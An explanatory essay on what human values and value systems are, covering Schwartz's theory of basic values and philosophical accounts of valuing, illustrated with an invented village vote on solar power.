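# Human values and personal value systems: what values are and how people order them

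## What the terms mean, with an example

A value is an abstract goal or standard, such as fairness or self-determination, that a person uses to judge many different actions and situations. A value system is a set of values ranked by their importance to one person. Social scientists and philosophers use both ideas to explain, among other things, how people who care about the same things can disagree about what to do. People tend not to distinguish the two in everyday speech, so a small invented example helps.

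Ana and Ben live in a village that must decide how to get its solar power. Option A is a shared scheme in which every household pays the same. Option B lets each household decide for itself. Ana and Ben both value fairness, self-determination and care for nature, and they agree that A is fairer and B gives households more freedom. Ana chooses A because she puts fairness first, while Ben chooses B because he puts self-determination first.

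Ana and Ben hold the same values, though a quarrel over the scheme could easily make it look otherwise. According to *Values psychological perspectives* (2015), an overview of the psychology of values, people distrust those they suspect of holding different values, partly because they presume that values drive behaviour. Ana might see Ben vote for B and conclude that he cares nothing for fairness. But he would vote for B whether he ranked fairness just below self-determination or didn't value it at all. To find out which, Ana would have to see him choose between two schemes that left households equally free and did as much for nature, but differed in how fairly they shared the cost. Ben, who does value fairness, would choose the fairer one.

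### Values, orderings and preferences

Ana and Ben hold the same values but order them differently. Psychologists call this ordering a person's value priorities, meaning the relative importance the person gives to each value. A preference is a ranking of concrete options. Ana prefers A to B and Ben prefers B to A because their value priorities differ.

An ordering applies to more situations than a preference. Ana's preference for A concerns one village and one pair of schemes, but her ordering covers any conflict between fairness and self-determination. It could matter again when her workplace draws up a holiday rota or her children argue about who has to wash up. The preference depends on more considerations, though, because it reflects everything Ana thinks is relevant to the choice, including her beliefs about what each scheme would cost and who would pay.

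Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, gives a simpler example from psychology, in which two people both believe that honesty is important but one gives it more weight when making decisions. Some computer scientists have adopted this usage. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) say that people hold different value systems when they weigh individual values differently. The philosophers Dietrich and List (2013) have a similar scheme in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*. They propose that a person's preferences depend on the reasons that motivate the person and on a "weighing relation" between different combinations of those reasons. In their terms, Ana and Ben have the same motivating reasons but weigh them differently. The fit is imperfect because Dietrich and List let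 people weigh whole combinations of reasons against each other, which allows for more than a simple list with fairness at the top.

Ana and Ben may not have known that they differed until the vote. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022), a summary by the psychologist behind one of the most widely used theories of values, holds that people are rarely conscious of their values affecting everyday decisions. They become aware of them when an action or judgement they are considering favours some values they cherish but goes against others. If someone in the village had proposed a scheme as fair as A and as free as B, Ana and Ben could both have voted for it without learning that they differed.

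Residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the Netherlands, faced a real decision similar to the village's. In an online consultation on energy policy, they divided points among several options and could explain their reasons in writing. Under one option the municipality would take the lead, and under another the residents would do it themselves. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used the answers to estimate how each resident ordered a list of values. This required keeping the same levels apart: the list of values, each person's ranking of it, and the points that person gave to the options. Self-determination was by far the most common value in the written reasons for the do-it-yourself option, but people also defended that option by appeal to cooperation or cost, and self-determination occasionally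 appeared among the reasons for letting the municipality lead. The parallel with Ana and Ben is loose, because fairness was not among the values analysed and most residents spread their points over more than one option.

### One preference, several orderings

Suppose that Ana's neighbour, Carla, also votes for A. Carla puts care for nature first, and she expects a shared scheme to cover more roofs than households would cover on their own, which is reason enough for her to choose A. An observer who saw only the ballots could not tell her from Ana. A person can order three values in more ways than there are options on the ballot, so some of the orderings must lead to the same vote. An option can also serve several values at once, and voters who choose it may differ in which of those values they care about most.

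The agreement between Ana and Carla depends on the options staying as they are. If A turned out to cover no more roofs than B, Carla would lose her reason for supporting it, but Ana would still have hers. This is a practical reason to know people's orderings as well as their votes. Liscio and colleagues argue that a policymaker considering subsidies for solar panels is better placed to design a lasting policy, and to handle similar decisions later, if they know what trade-off lay behind citizens' choices, such as sustainability against economic efficiency.

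It is therefore risky to infer how people order their values from their preferences. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, discusses a survey question about the most important goals for one's country. A respondent who picks the protection of free speech presumably values intellectual openness and tolerance, but the same answer might come from an intolerant member of a conservative fringe group who fears government control. Similarly, a homeowner with solar panels may have been thinking of sustainability, economic efficiency, both, or something else.

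Research on American voters shows how common this is. *Renewable energy offers common ground for Democrats, Republicans* (Ferguson, 2018) describes work by the sociologists Christine Horne and Emily Kennedy, who interviewed registered Democrats and Republicans at home in Washington state and ran a national online survey. Supporters of both parties favoured renewable energy and saw solar panels as a sensible use of money and a step towards self-sufficiency. The Democrats, unlike the Republicans, also strongly associated the panels with protecting the environment and helping other people. One conservative, Ted, admired people with rooftop panels because he thought they were smart and frugal, and he doubted that they had the environment in mind at all. *Study shows strong support for renewable energy regardless of political leanings* (EESI, 2020) describes a Yale study with a similar result.

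These studies are good evidence that people reach the same preference for different reasons, but weaker evidence that they order their values differently. Ted may care about nature as much as any Democrat but not believe that solar panels help it much, in which case he and the Democrats disagree about the facts.

People who know they disagree about priorities can still act on a preference they share. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that in much of law, the parties to a controversy try to agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without settling fundamental principles. He regards this as an important source of social stability and a way for diverse people to show each other respect. On his account, Ana and Carla can vote for the same scheme without settling whether fairness matters more than nature.

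Two villagers can also order their values the same way and still disagree about option A. Both may put fairness first, but one thinks equal payments are fair and the other thinks richer households should pay more. A difference in preference therefore doesn't prove a difference in ordering. Ana and Ben are a clear example only because the story stipulates that they agree about what each option would do.

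### Worth and standard

So far "value" has meant a standard such as fairness. In the first half of Williams and Albert's *Values*, a 1968 encyclopedia entry, the sociologist Robin Williams points out that people also use the word for the rating they give an object, and switch freely between the two meanings. Someone who remarks that industrialised countries place a high value on formal education is reporting how those countries rate it, but not why. If the speaker says that education is good because it makes the economy more efficient, the listener also learns the standard behind the rating, which is economic efficiency. Williams considers value in the sense of a standard usually the more important one for social science.

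Steinert reports that most psychologists use "value" in the singular for a quality that an object has or that people attribute to it, and "values" in the plural for the broad goals, guiding principles or ideals that people consider important. The convention is useful but imperfect, because people also call a single principle, such as fairness, "a value".

After the village vote, Ana might say that the shared scheme is of great value to everyone. She is then talking about the scheme's worth, while fairness is the standard she uses to judge it. Mixing the two makes an explanation circular. If the scheme itself counted as one of Ana's values, saying that she chose it because of her values would only mean that she chose it because she thinks well of it, and Ben's friends would understand her no better. Fairness does help explain her choice, because she would also apply it to other schemes and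 to matters unrelated to electricity.

The two uses meet when people rate the standards they use to judge other things, such as solar schemes. Ana does this when she puts fairness above self-determination. Her ordering shows how much worth she gives each standard relative to the others.

### Whose value system, and whether it is right

"Value system" is as ambiguous as "value". Writers on culture use it for the values of a whole society, and in everyday politics people say that a party or a region has conservative or liberal values, just as a person can. In the second half of the 1968 entry, the anthropologist Ethel Albert warns that a cultural value system "does not describe the values of any individual". The researcher constructs it by fitting together the differing values of many individuals and groups as complementary parts of a whole. An account of the village's value system would have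 to include both Ana's and Ben's values, and it might not match either of them.

Some technical work uses the term differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) defines a person's value system as a ranking of options by how well they fit the person's values taken together. By that definition, Ana and Carla have the same value system on the solar vote, although they put different values first. Readers who move between psychology and computer science have to check which definition an author is using.

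People can describe a value system without endorsing it. "Ben puts self-determination first" is true or false depending on how Ben orders his values, so Ana can fully accept it and still think his priorities are wrong. "Self-determination ought to come first" is a different claim, which evidence about Ben cannot establish.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between two senses of the word "morality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* separates a descriptive sense, in which a morality is a code of conduct that some group puts forward or some individual accepts, from a normative sense, in which it is the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. Barrett (2026), in *Morality*, contrasts what actually is good or bad with what people judge to be so, and adds that cognitive scientists have typically studied people's judgments.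 The distinction also applies to value systems, even though they include things that have little to do with morality, such as a taste for novelty and excitement. Liscio and colleagues class their own estimates of residents' value rankings as descriptive, as distinct from theories about how rational agents ought to behave.

This distinction does not depend on whether any ordering of values is the correct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that ethical relativists deny there is a universal morality beyond those that societies and individuals actually have. A relativist and her opponent could still agree completely on how Ben orders his values. But they could not treat Ben as another outside observer. According to the encyclopedia, accepting a description of someone's morality has no implications for one's own conduct if one is neither that person nor a member of the group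 whose morality it is. Ana can accept the description as a fact about her neighbour, but if Ben accepts it, he also acknowledges a priority that he acts on.

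## How social scientists define a value

Ben's vote for option B shows that he wanted B more than A, but not whether he acted on a value or merely disliked committees. To tell the difference, an observer needs a definition, and social scientists have offered many. Some early definitions treated the things people care about as values. In a study of Polish peasants published between 1918 and 1920, the sociologists William Thomas and Florian Znaniecki defined a social value as anything that has a meaning for the members of a group and can become an object of their activity. In 1950 the sociologist Howard Becker called a value "any object of any need". By these definitions, which Luigi Tomasi collects in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, the village's solar panels could themselves be values.

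Three later definitions, by the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn and the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz, treat values as people's ideas about what is worth wanting or doing. The definitions largely overlap, but each states something the others only imply.

### The desired and the desirable

Kluckhohn proposed in 1951 that a value is a conception of the desirable that influences which ways, means and ends of action a person or group selects. By "the desirable" he meant what people think it right or proper to want, whether or not they want it. In one of his examples, a football player badly wants to get drunk after his first big game but doesn't regard it as desirable, because he also values achievement and loyalty to his team. In another, a man goes to church on Sunday when he would much rather play golf.

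Kluckhohn also distinguished values from mere preferences. If Smith eats spinach because he likes it better than broccoli, spinach is not one of his values. Kluckhohn thought it would become one if Smith defended his choice by citing its vitamins. It seems tidier, though, to say that Smith then values health and judges spinach by that standard.

People can hold a value without ever having put it into words. Ben may never have said that self-determination matters to him, but an observer might infer it from the choices he makes over time. Kluckhohn required the observer to be able to state the value in terms that Ben could understand and then accept or reject. This keeps researchers from attributing values to people who could never recognise them as their own.

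Robin Williams, in his half of the encyclopedia entry by Williams and Albert, considers this definition "highly socialized" because it rules out values that are purely a matter of pleasure. He prefers to start with a much broader idea, in which anything good or bad may count as a value, and narrow it for particular purposes. Even this broad idea excludes an involuntary blink, which involves no selection. Williams suggests that all values contain some thought and some feeling, and steer people towards some things and away from others. A narrow definition is more precise, but researchers who adopt one may overlook whatever falls outside it.

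### A belief about what is preferable

In 1973, Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that a way of behaving or a state of existence is preferable to its opposite. Steinert explains that Rokeach called desirable states, such as self-respect and pleasure, terminal values, and desirable ways of behaving, such as politeness and courage, instrumental values. Ana's value of fairness could be either kind. She may want to live in a village where people share costs fairly, or she may want to deal fairly with people herself.

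In this definition, "preferable" means better than the opposite. Anyone who believes that honesty is better than dishonesty values honesty in Rokeach's sense, whether or not they think honesty matters more than kindness. Rokeach treated the relative importance of a person's values separately, as their value system.

"Enduring" reflects his picture of personality as concentric layers. Beliefs about oneself are at the centre, values lie just outside them, and attitudes to the world, people and events come next. On this view, Ben could change his mind about solar panels fairly easily, but would have to change much more of himself to stop caring about self-determination.

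Rokeach thought that everyone has the same 36 values, 18 of each kind, and that people differ in how they rank them. According to *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994), he gathered a vast number of values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits. He then kept those that differed most in meaning and correlated least with one another. He had no theory of what kinds of value there are, and he admitted that he could not yet claim his list was comprehensive or applied everywhere.

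### A goal that holds across situations

Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. He keeps Kluckhohn's emphasis on the desirable and Rokeach's idea that values are beliefs, but he makes the goal central and states explicitly that a value applies to many situations. Security and independence are values under this definition. Thirst is not, because a glass of water ends it, and neither is a preference for blue ties, because it covers only ties.

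When people call values abstract, they mean that a value specifies a way in which things can be better or worse, but not which things. Williams gives the example of equality, which people can apply to relations between husband and wife, between brothers, or between teacher and student. Achievement has a similar range, since the same concern with excellence can shape what people expect of an athlete, a scientist or a politician.

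Values are so general that people who appeal to the same one may disagree about what it requires. Two villagers who both put fairness first, for example, may disagree about equal payments. Roccas and Sagiv (2017) report in *Values and Behavior* that people have invoked equality both to defend and to oppose affirmative action. Australian politicians on opposite sides of the climate change debate likewise appealed to the national interest and to preserving the country's way of life.

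A value matters more in some situations than in others. Steinert explains that, on Schwartz's account, a value is important wherever a situation has implications for it. If Ben values self-determination, that value bears on who controls his electricity supply but hardly on which of two identical cables he buys. He holds the value across situations in the sense that he doesn't have to adopt it again each time it becomes relevant.

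### Norms, attitudes, needs and traits

Norms are rules about what particular people should or should not do in given circumstances. Williams gives the example of the norm that a teacher must not show favouritism in grading. A teacher who gives a favourite pupil a better mark treats the others unequally and misreports the quality of the work, and may also hurt pupils who tried just as hard. The norm can therefore serve equality, honesty and humanitarianism at once. Each of those values also supports many other norms, so nobody can infer a person's values directly from the rules they follow.

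The boundary between norms and values is less clear for very general rules. "Be honest" looks like a norm, but Williams points out that it gives little guidance until people know what counts as honest in the circumstances. It presents honesty as desirable, so it is hard to distinguish from a value. By contrast, "Every household pays the same" would become a norm if the village adopted option A, and fairness would be Ana's reason for accepting it.

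An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something more specific, such as Ana's approval of option A. In 2002 and 2003, the European Social Survey asked respondents whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz compares the answers of more than 35,000 people with their values. Those who gave more importance to tradition and conformity were less likely to agree, while those who gave more importance to universalism (concern for all people and for nature) or to pleasure were more likely to agree. The answer expresses an attitude because it concerns one issue, and several values are related to it.

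Many researchers have tried to measure values by asking about attitudes to religion, politics or work. In the proposal published as the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), Schwartz attributes this partly to the lack of a comprehensive theory and criticizes the approach for producing a piecemeal understanding of the issues. For example, a researcher who asks only about work may learn that someone wants independence at work, but not whether it matters to them elsewhere.

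According to Williams, needs arise from a deficiency or disruption, as hunger does. A need and a value can have the same name. Someone who values security thinks safety and stability are worth pursuing, whereas Roccas and Sagiv describe a man who has a strong need for security but wishes he were less anxious and more willing to take risks. Needs and values also influence each other. For example, a person who values duty may come to feel a need to relieve the discomfort of having neglected it.

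Traits describe what a person is like. Someone who has helped a stranger might explain this by saying "I'm an agreeable person" or "I think it's important to help". According to Roccas and Sagiv, the first explanation refers to a trait and the second to a value, which can also justify the act. People seldom regret their values, but they may regret their traits, as when an introvert would like to be more outgoing. In studies that Roccas and Sagiv report, students and other adults rated their satisfaction with their own values at 4.32 and 4.36 on a five-point scale, and people considered their values closer to their ideal selves than their traits were. This is to be expected to some extent, since asking people about their values already means asking what they consider important and worthy.

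### Are values motives?

Social scientists appear to contradict each other about how values relate to motives. Williams states that "values are not motives", and he quotes Kluckhohn in support. Schwartz calls values "a motivational construct" and distinguishes them by the kind of goal each expresses. Roccas and Sagiv, who work with his theory, call values "cognitive representations of basic motivations".

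Much of the conflict arises because the two sides mean different things by "motive". Suppose that Ana speaks up for equal payments at the village meeting. She may want her neighbours' approval, or she may be angry with a household that dodged an earlier bill. Kluckhohn and Williams use "motive" for particular wishes and impulses like these, any of which might move her to speak. Ana could lose all of them and still value fairness. Williams adopts Kluckhohn's view that many different motives can reinforce a person's commitment to a value, and that the strength of the value doesn't depend on any one of them.

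Schwartz uses "motivational" in a more general sense, for goals that people pursue over many occasions. He does not equate Ana's fairness with her anger. Williams accepts that values can move people, and mentions someone who aspires to high standards of craftsmanship. Kluckhohn offered psychologists an alternative definition close to Schwartz's, in which a value is the aspect of motivation that refers to personal or cultural standards and does not arise solely from the tensions of the moment.

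The two sides do differ over how to count values. Two villagers may both believe that people should help their neighbours, one out of concern for them and the other for fear of what people would say. For Kluckhohn and Williams, the villagers can hold the same value from different motives. Schwartz distinguishes values by their goals. He observes that benevolence and conformity both promote cooperation, but people who act from benevolence have internalized its aim, while those who act from conformity cooperate to avoid bad consequences for themselves. By his criterion, the first villager expresses benevolence and the second conformity.

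This matters when interpreting what people say about their values. Schwartz lists "helpful" as a benevolence value. The second villager might sincerely call helpfulness very important, and a researcher would then wrongly conclude that he cares about others.

### Ten values and three human requirements

Values differ in their goals, and Schwartz derives these goals from three requirements that all individuals and societies must meet: satisfying biological needs, coordinating people's actions, and ensuring that groups survive and function smoothly. To meet these requirements together, people must be able to talk about them, so they turn them into goals and give them names.

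Schwartz derives ten broad values from people's needs as organisms, the demands of social interaction, and what groups need to last. Conformity, for example, is a value because people can't deal smoothly with each other, and groups can't last, unless individuals restrain actions that might hurt others. Self-direction comes partly from people's need as organisms to master their surroundings, and partly from social interaction, which requires some autonomy and independence.

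| Value | Goal | Requirements behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Interaction, group |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Interaction, group |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Biological |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Biological |
| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action | Biological, interaction |
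| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people and nature | Biological, group |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | Biological, interaction, group |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group |
| Conformity | Self-restraint, so as not to upset others or break social rules | Interaction, group |
| Security | A safe and stable self, society and relationships | Biological, interaction, group |

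Schwartz's list of values includes hedonism, although Williams thought Kluckhohn's definition would exclude purely hedonic values. Hedonism meets Schwartz's definition when people treat enjoyment as a principle to live by, rather than just liking a particular cake.

The derivation is plausible but not a proof, because another theorist could start from the same requirements and divide the goals differently. Schwartz himself adds the condition that universalism emerges when people come into contact with outsiders and realise that groups depend on one another and that natural resources are scarce. He also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, which would cover goals such as inner harmony and meaning in life. He doubted that it followed from the three requirements, and therefore that people in all cultures would recognise it.

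To test whether Schwartz's list of ten basic values was complete, researchers in 18 countries added values to his survey that seemed important in their own cultures and were missing from it. They assigned each addition in advance to one of the ten. The additions correlated with the existing items as expected, and the researchers found no further basic value. Schwartz acknowledges that no such test can be definitive. The goals that define the ten values are also broad enough that a new value will usually fit under one of them.

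People can recognise a goal as a value without sharing it. Roccas and Sagiv argue that even the values most people rank lowest are desirable to some degree. They cite average ratings for power of about 2.4 on a scale where 0 means "not important" and 3 means "important". But the scale also includes −1, for values that respondents oppose, and some people could give power that rating even though the average is about 2.4. Schwartz included this option because people in one culture may reject a goal that people in another find desirable.

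In Schwartz's scheme, Ben's self-determination belongs to self-direction. Ana's fairness comes closest to equality and social justice, which Schwartz places under universalism, along with protecting the environment. On his list of ten values, Ana and her neighbour Carla, who puts care for nature first, could therefore both be classed as ranking universalism highest.

### The circle

Schwartz's second claim is that pursuing one of the ten values often makes it easier or harder to pursue another. Someone intent on personal success tends to have less time for people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Someone who accepts inherited customs finds it harder to seek novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity usually go together, because both lead to behaviour that a person's close group approves of.

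Schwartz represents these relations as a circle. Starting from power, the order is achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, then conformity and tradition, and finally security, which is next to power. Neighbouring values have related goals. Power and achievement both involve superiority and esteem, while security and power both help people control threats. Values on opposite sides of the circle have conflicting goals.

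Conformity and tradition share one slice of the circle because both require people to put what others expect before their own wishes. Conformity means deferring to people one often deals with, such as parents, teachers or bosses, whose demands may change, whereas tradition means deferring to customs and ideas inherited from the past. Tradition is nearer the edge because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the other side.

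Two oppositions summarise the arrangement. One sets openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other sets self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz later added that the values on one side of the circle, such as security and conformity, help people cope with anxiety, while those on the other, such as stimulation and universalism, express motivations free of anxiety.

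The distance between two values on the circle shows how compatible their goals are. It does not show how much either value matters to anyone, so the circle is not a ranking. Schwartz holds that people differ substantially in the importance they give to the ten values, but that the same pattern of conflict and compatibility organises all ten. The same circle can therefore describe both Ana's and Ben's values even if they put different values first.

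A person can also give high importance to opposing values. The theory allows for an ambitious surgeon who cares deeply about her friends, and implies only that she will often have to choose between her ambition and her friends. Schwartz points out that people pursue competing values through different acts and at different times.

Universalism and self-direction are neighbours on the circle because, Schwartz says, both involve relying on one's own judgement and being comfortable with diversity. Yet in the village they support opposite options. The circle describes what tends to happen when people pursue these goals, so two neighbouring values can still conflict in a particular choice.

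### Evidence from different countries

The main evidence for the circle comes from surveys in which people rate how important many specific values are to them. Researchers calculate how strongly the ratings of each pair of values are associated, then use a statistical technique called multidimensional scaling to map the values. Two values lie close together on the map if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. If the theory is right, the values should fall into regions in the predicted order around the circle.

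By 1994 Schwartz had data from 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. He regarded their diversity as a strong test of the theory. However, 83 of the samples were of schoolteachers or university students, and he recognised that the test covered only contemporary literate cultures. He later reported evidence for the same structure in samples from 67 nations.

These maps are indirect evidence for the explanation behind the circle. The theory is about conflicts people experience when they act on their values, but the maps show which values the same people tend to rate highly. If pursuing achievement gets in the way of benevolence, people would probably rarely put both near the top. The pattern could also have other causes, such as parents or schools teaching certain values together.

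Researchers can also use the circle to predict how values relate to opinions and behaviour. If voting for a left-wing party goes most strongly with universalism and least with security, the association should weaken step by step around the circle from universalism to security, in either direction. Researchers can therefore use two values to predict the pattern for all ten, and then try to explain any value that doesn't fit.

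### From ten values to nineteen

It is less certain how distinct the ten values are. Knoppen (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, notes that researchers in early studies had trouble telling them apart using confirmatory factor analysis. This method tests whether answers to questions about one value group together or blend with answers about others. If they blend, researchers have reason to doubt that they are measuring ten separate values.

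Schwartz had said from the start that the values form a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, and that his division of it into ten was arbitrary. He therefore expected answers about neighbouring values to overlap. On this view, only overlap between opposing values would count against the theory. This is a fair reply to the statistical objection, but accepting it means giving up the idea that there are exactly ten basic values.

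Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012). They looked for distinct ideas within each original definition and for goals that might lie between two neighbouring values. They then checked their proposals against maps from 344 earlier samples in 83 countries and against factor analyses, including one by Knoppen and Willem Saris.

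Self-direction became two values, independence of thought and independence of action. On the maps, thought was closer to universalism and action was closer to stimulation. Power became three values: dominance over people, control of material resources, and "face", the protection of one's public image, which has elements of both power and security. Stimulation, hedonism and achievement remained single values, though the definition of achievement now referred to success in the eyes of others and no longer mentioned competence.

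The finer divisions can change how researchers explain an opinion. A study in Italy, Spain and Germany divided security into concern for the stability of society and concern for personal safety. In all three countries, the first strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while the second did not predict it. A single score for security would have hidden this difference. The refined theory also separates protecting nature from concern for other people, so it could distinguish Carla from Ana.

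Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values with a new questionnaire, which 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries completed. The factor analyses distinguished all 19, and the maps largely supported the predicted order. Schwartz and colleagues did not intend the 19 values to make the original ten obsolete. Researchers can merge neighbouring values to recover the ten, or use only the four broad groups at the ends of the two oppositions.

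### How universal is the circle?

Critics have also questioned whether the circle has the same shape everywhere. In 2011, Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz found that it fitted somewhat less well in less developed societies. Strack and Dobewall, in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, thought that "somewhat" understated the problem. They analysed 98 samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey and concluded that the structure was an ellipse in the less developed countries. An ellipse is narrower in one direction, which suggests that one of the two oppositions separated people's values less sharply there. This seriously qualifies the claim that the structure is universal, but it challenges the theory less than a different order of values would.

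A map of this kind can't show where values come from, even if it looks the same in every country. In *Values in psychological network systems compared across groups*, Stanciu (2024) revisits the theory's idea that people in all cultures derive their values from the same limited set of existential questions. He proposes that a person's wellbeing indicates how far those questions are resolved, so he models values and wellbeing together as a network whose parts influence one another.

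Other recent researchers have used Schwartz's theory to organize work that began without it. *Unifying work values* (2025) extends the circle to what people want from their jobs, where researchers had accumulated lists of values with little theory to connect them. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values* (2025) uses Rokeach's 36 values to build reliable measures of eight of Schwartz's ten, all except power and tradition. Some of these measures use only one or two items. They would let researchers use answers to Rokeach's survey to study how those eight values change over time.

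## What it takes for a person to hold a value

Fairness is a value by Schwartz's definition, but that doesn't settle what must be true of Ana for it to be one of her values. She may say that fairness matters to her, but people also say such things out of politeness or habit. Philosophers use the word "valuing" for the attitude a person has towards something that matters to them. Some think valuing is a kind of desire, some think it is a kind of belief, and others think it requires a pattern of feeling, thinking and acting.

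Wanting something is not enough to value it, as Kluckhohn's distinction between the desired and the desirable implies. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) adds the case of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player sees nothing good about the injury, not even a good that other considerations outweigh.

People can also have lasting desires for things they don't value. Watson imagines a man who regards his sexual inclinations as the work of the devil, and contrasts him with a celibate who thinks sex is worthwhile but expects a life of abstinence to be more fulfilling. Only the celibate gives up something he values when he abstains.

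Even a desire that feels moral may not express a value. People who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong may still shrink from it when they no longer see any justification for staying married. They may feel guilty and call divorce wicked, but Watson denies that they value avoiding it, because their aversion comes from their upbringing rather than their present judgement. Ana's discomfort at unequal bills could also be left over from her upbringing.

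### Wanting to want

An alcoholic may want a drink but wish she didn't. This suggests that people's values depend on which desires they want to have. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1989 that "valuing is just desiring to desire", a formula that Jahn and Beck discuss in *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (2023). On this view, Ana values fairness if she wants to want things to be fair. The squash player presumably has no wish to want to hurt people, so he doesn't value hurting them.

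Lewis explains valuing in terms of desires to avoid a circular definition. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of the 1989 paper, defines a value as something of the appropriate category that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. If valuing something simply meant believing it to be a value, this definition would be circular. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, credits Lewis with pointing out that any theory that explains valuing something as believing it valuable risks this circularity unless it also explains what that belief consists in.

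Lewis's formula has trouble with a man who wants to know what it is like to crave heroin but doesn't want to take any. Watson borrows the case from Harry Frankfurt, who had used desires about desires to explain free will. The man desires to desire heroin, so Lewis's formula, read literally, implies that he values it. A defender of Lewis could add that to value something, a person must want the desire for it because of what it is, not for the experience of having the desire. But if people want to desire fairness because of what it is, they come close to judging that it is worth desiring, and Lewis meant to explain valuing without such a judgement.

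Watson's main objection to Frankfurt, which also applies to Lewis's later account, is that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If Ana wants to dodge her bill but also wants not to want this, we still need to explain why the second desire represents her values and the first does not. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Watson found this arbitrary unless something other than a further desire explained the commitment.

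He also thought that Frankfurt had the usual order backwards. People deciding what to do ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and seldom begin by asking which of their desires to act on. Ana thinks about the bills before she thinks about her own desires. Once she concludes that everyone should pay the same, she has a reason to want to act on her desire for equal payments, so her desire about her desires follows from what she already values.

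Michael Bratman replaces the higher desire with a policy. On his account, people value something when they desire it and have a policy of treating that desire as providing a justifying end when they deliberate. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, ask whether Ana could have such a policy while believing that the desire gave her no real reason to act. If she could, the policy seems too empty to mark the desire as specially hers. If she couldn't, having the policy looks much the same as believing she has a reason.

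### Believing that something is valuable

Michael Smith wrote in 1992 that "valuing is believing valuable". He explained that to believe something valuable is to believe that we have a normative reason, which is a reason that would justify an action and not merely explain it. On this view, Ana values fairness if she believes there is good reason to be fair.

In his contribution to the 1989 symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*, with Lewis and Johnston, Smith addressed the concern that a belief can't be a value because people can believe something without doing anything about it. He argued that judging an act desirable normally brings some desire to do it. People deliberate in order to act, and deliberation would be pointless if someone could conclude that an option was desirable and coherently add "but so what?" Tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can prevent the judgment from producing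 the desire, and Smith considered people irrational to the extent that this happens to them.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, whom Kubala quotes, distinguishes judging the Icelandic sagas valuable from being emotionally and motivationally invested in them. Many people who have never read one would agree that they are great literature. Kubala sees nothing irrational in this, because people have limited time and feeling but can recognise the value of any number of things.

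Smith could reply that admirers of the sagas needn't think they have any particular reason to read them, and so lack the belief he has in mind. That reply works less well for fairness. Suppose one of Ana's neighbours agrees that he has good reason to share costs fairly, but has never felt anything about it or taken it into account. On Smith's theory, this neighbour values fairness and is irrational. It seems more natural to say that he thinks well of fairness without valuing it.

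Smith has since changed part of the larger theory. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) argues that his earlier book, *The Moral Problem*, wrongly explained what makes intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) open to reasoned criticism. He now looks for a better explanation in the nature of agency.

### Watson's two systems

Watson divides a person's psychology into two overlapping systems. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, combined with factual beliefs, lead the person to judge what to do, all things considered. The motivational system consists of the considerations that move the person to act. If Ana judges that she ought to pay her full share but keeps the money because she wants a new coat, her motivation conflicts with her judgment about what to do. Watson thought the possibility of such conflict explains how people can act intentionally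 but unfreely, as kleptomaniacs do.

For Watson, people's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, when calm and honest with themselves, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Calm matters because desires can influence a person's judgement while they last. Ana might be so angry with a neighbour one evening that she thinks he deserves a larger bill, and be ashamed of this by morning. Watson admitted that few people have a coherent plan of life, but he thought everyone has some long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend.

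In 1975 Watson also held that to think something good is already to desire it. If Ana were never inclined to act on her supposed concern for fairness, even in suitable circumstances, he would have concluded that it wasn't her evaluation. He gave up the assumption that judgement and desire are linked in this way in 1987. Kubala quotes him as saying that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good", a mistake because judging good "has no invariable connection with motivation". He could still distinguish what people value from what moves them, but he could no longer explain valuing as a judgement of worth alone.

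### Scheffler's four conditions

Samuel Scheffler's essay *Valuing* (2010) supplies more. In Scheffler's view, as Kubala presents it, people who value something for its own sake:

1. believe that it is good, valuable or worthy;
2. are susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on the context;
3. are disposed to experience those emotions as merited or appropriate;
4. are disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when they deliberate about relevant matters.

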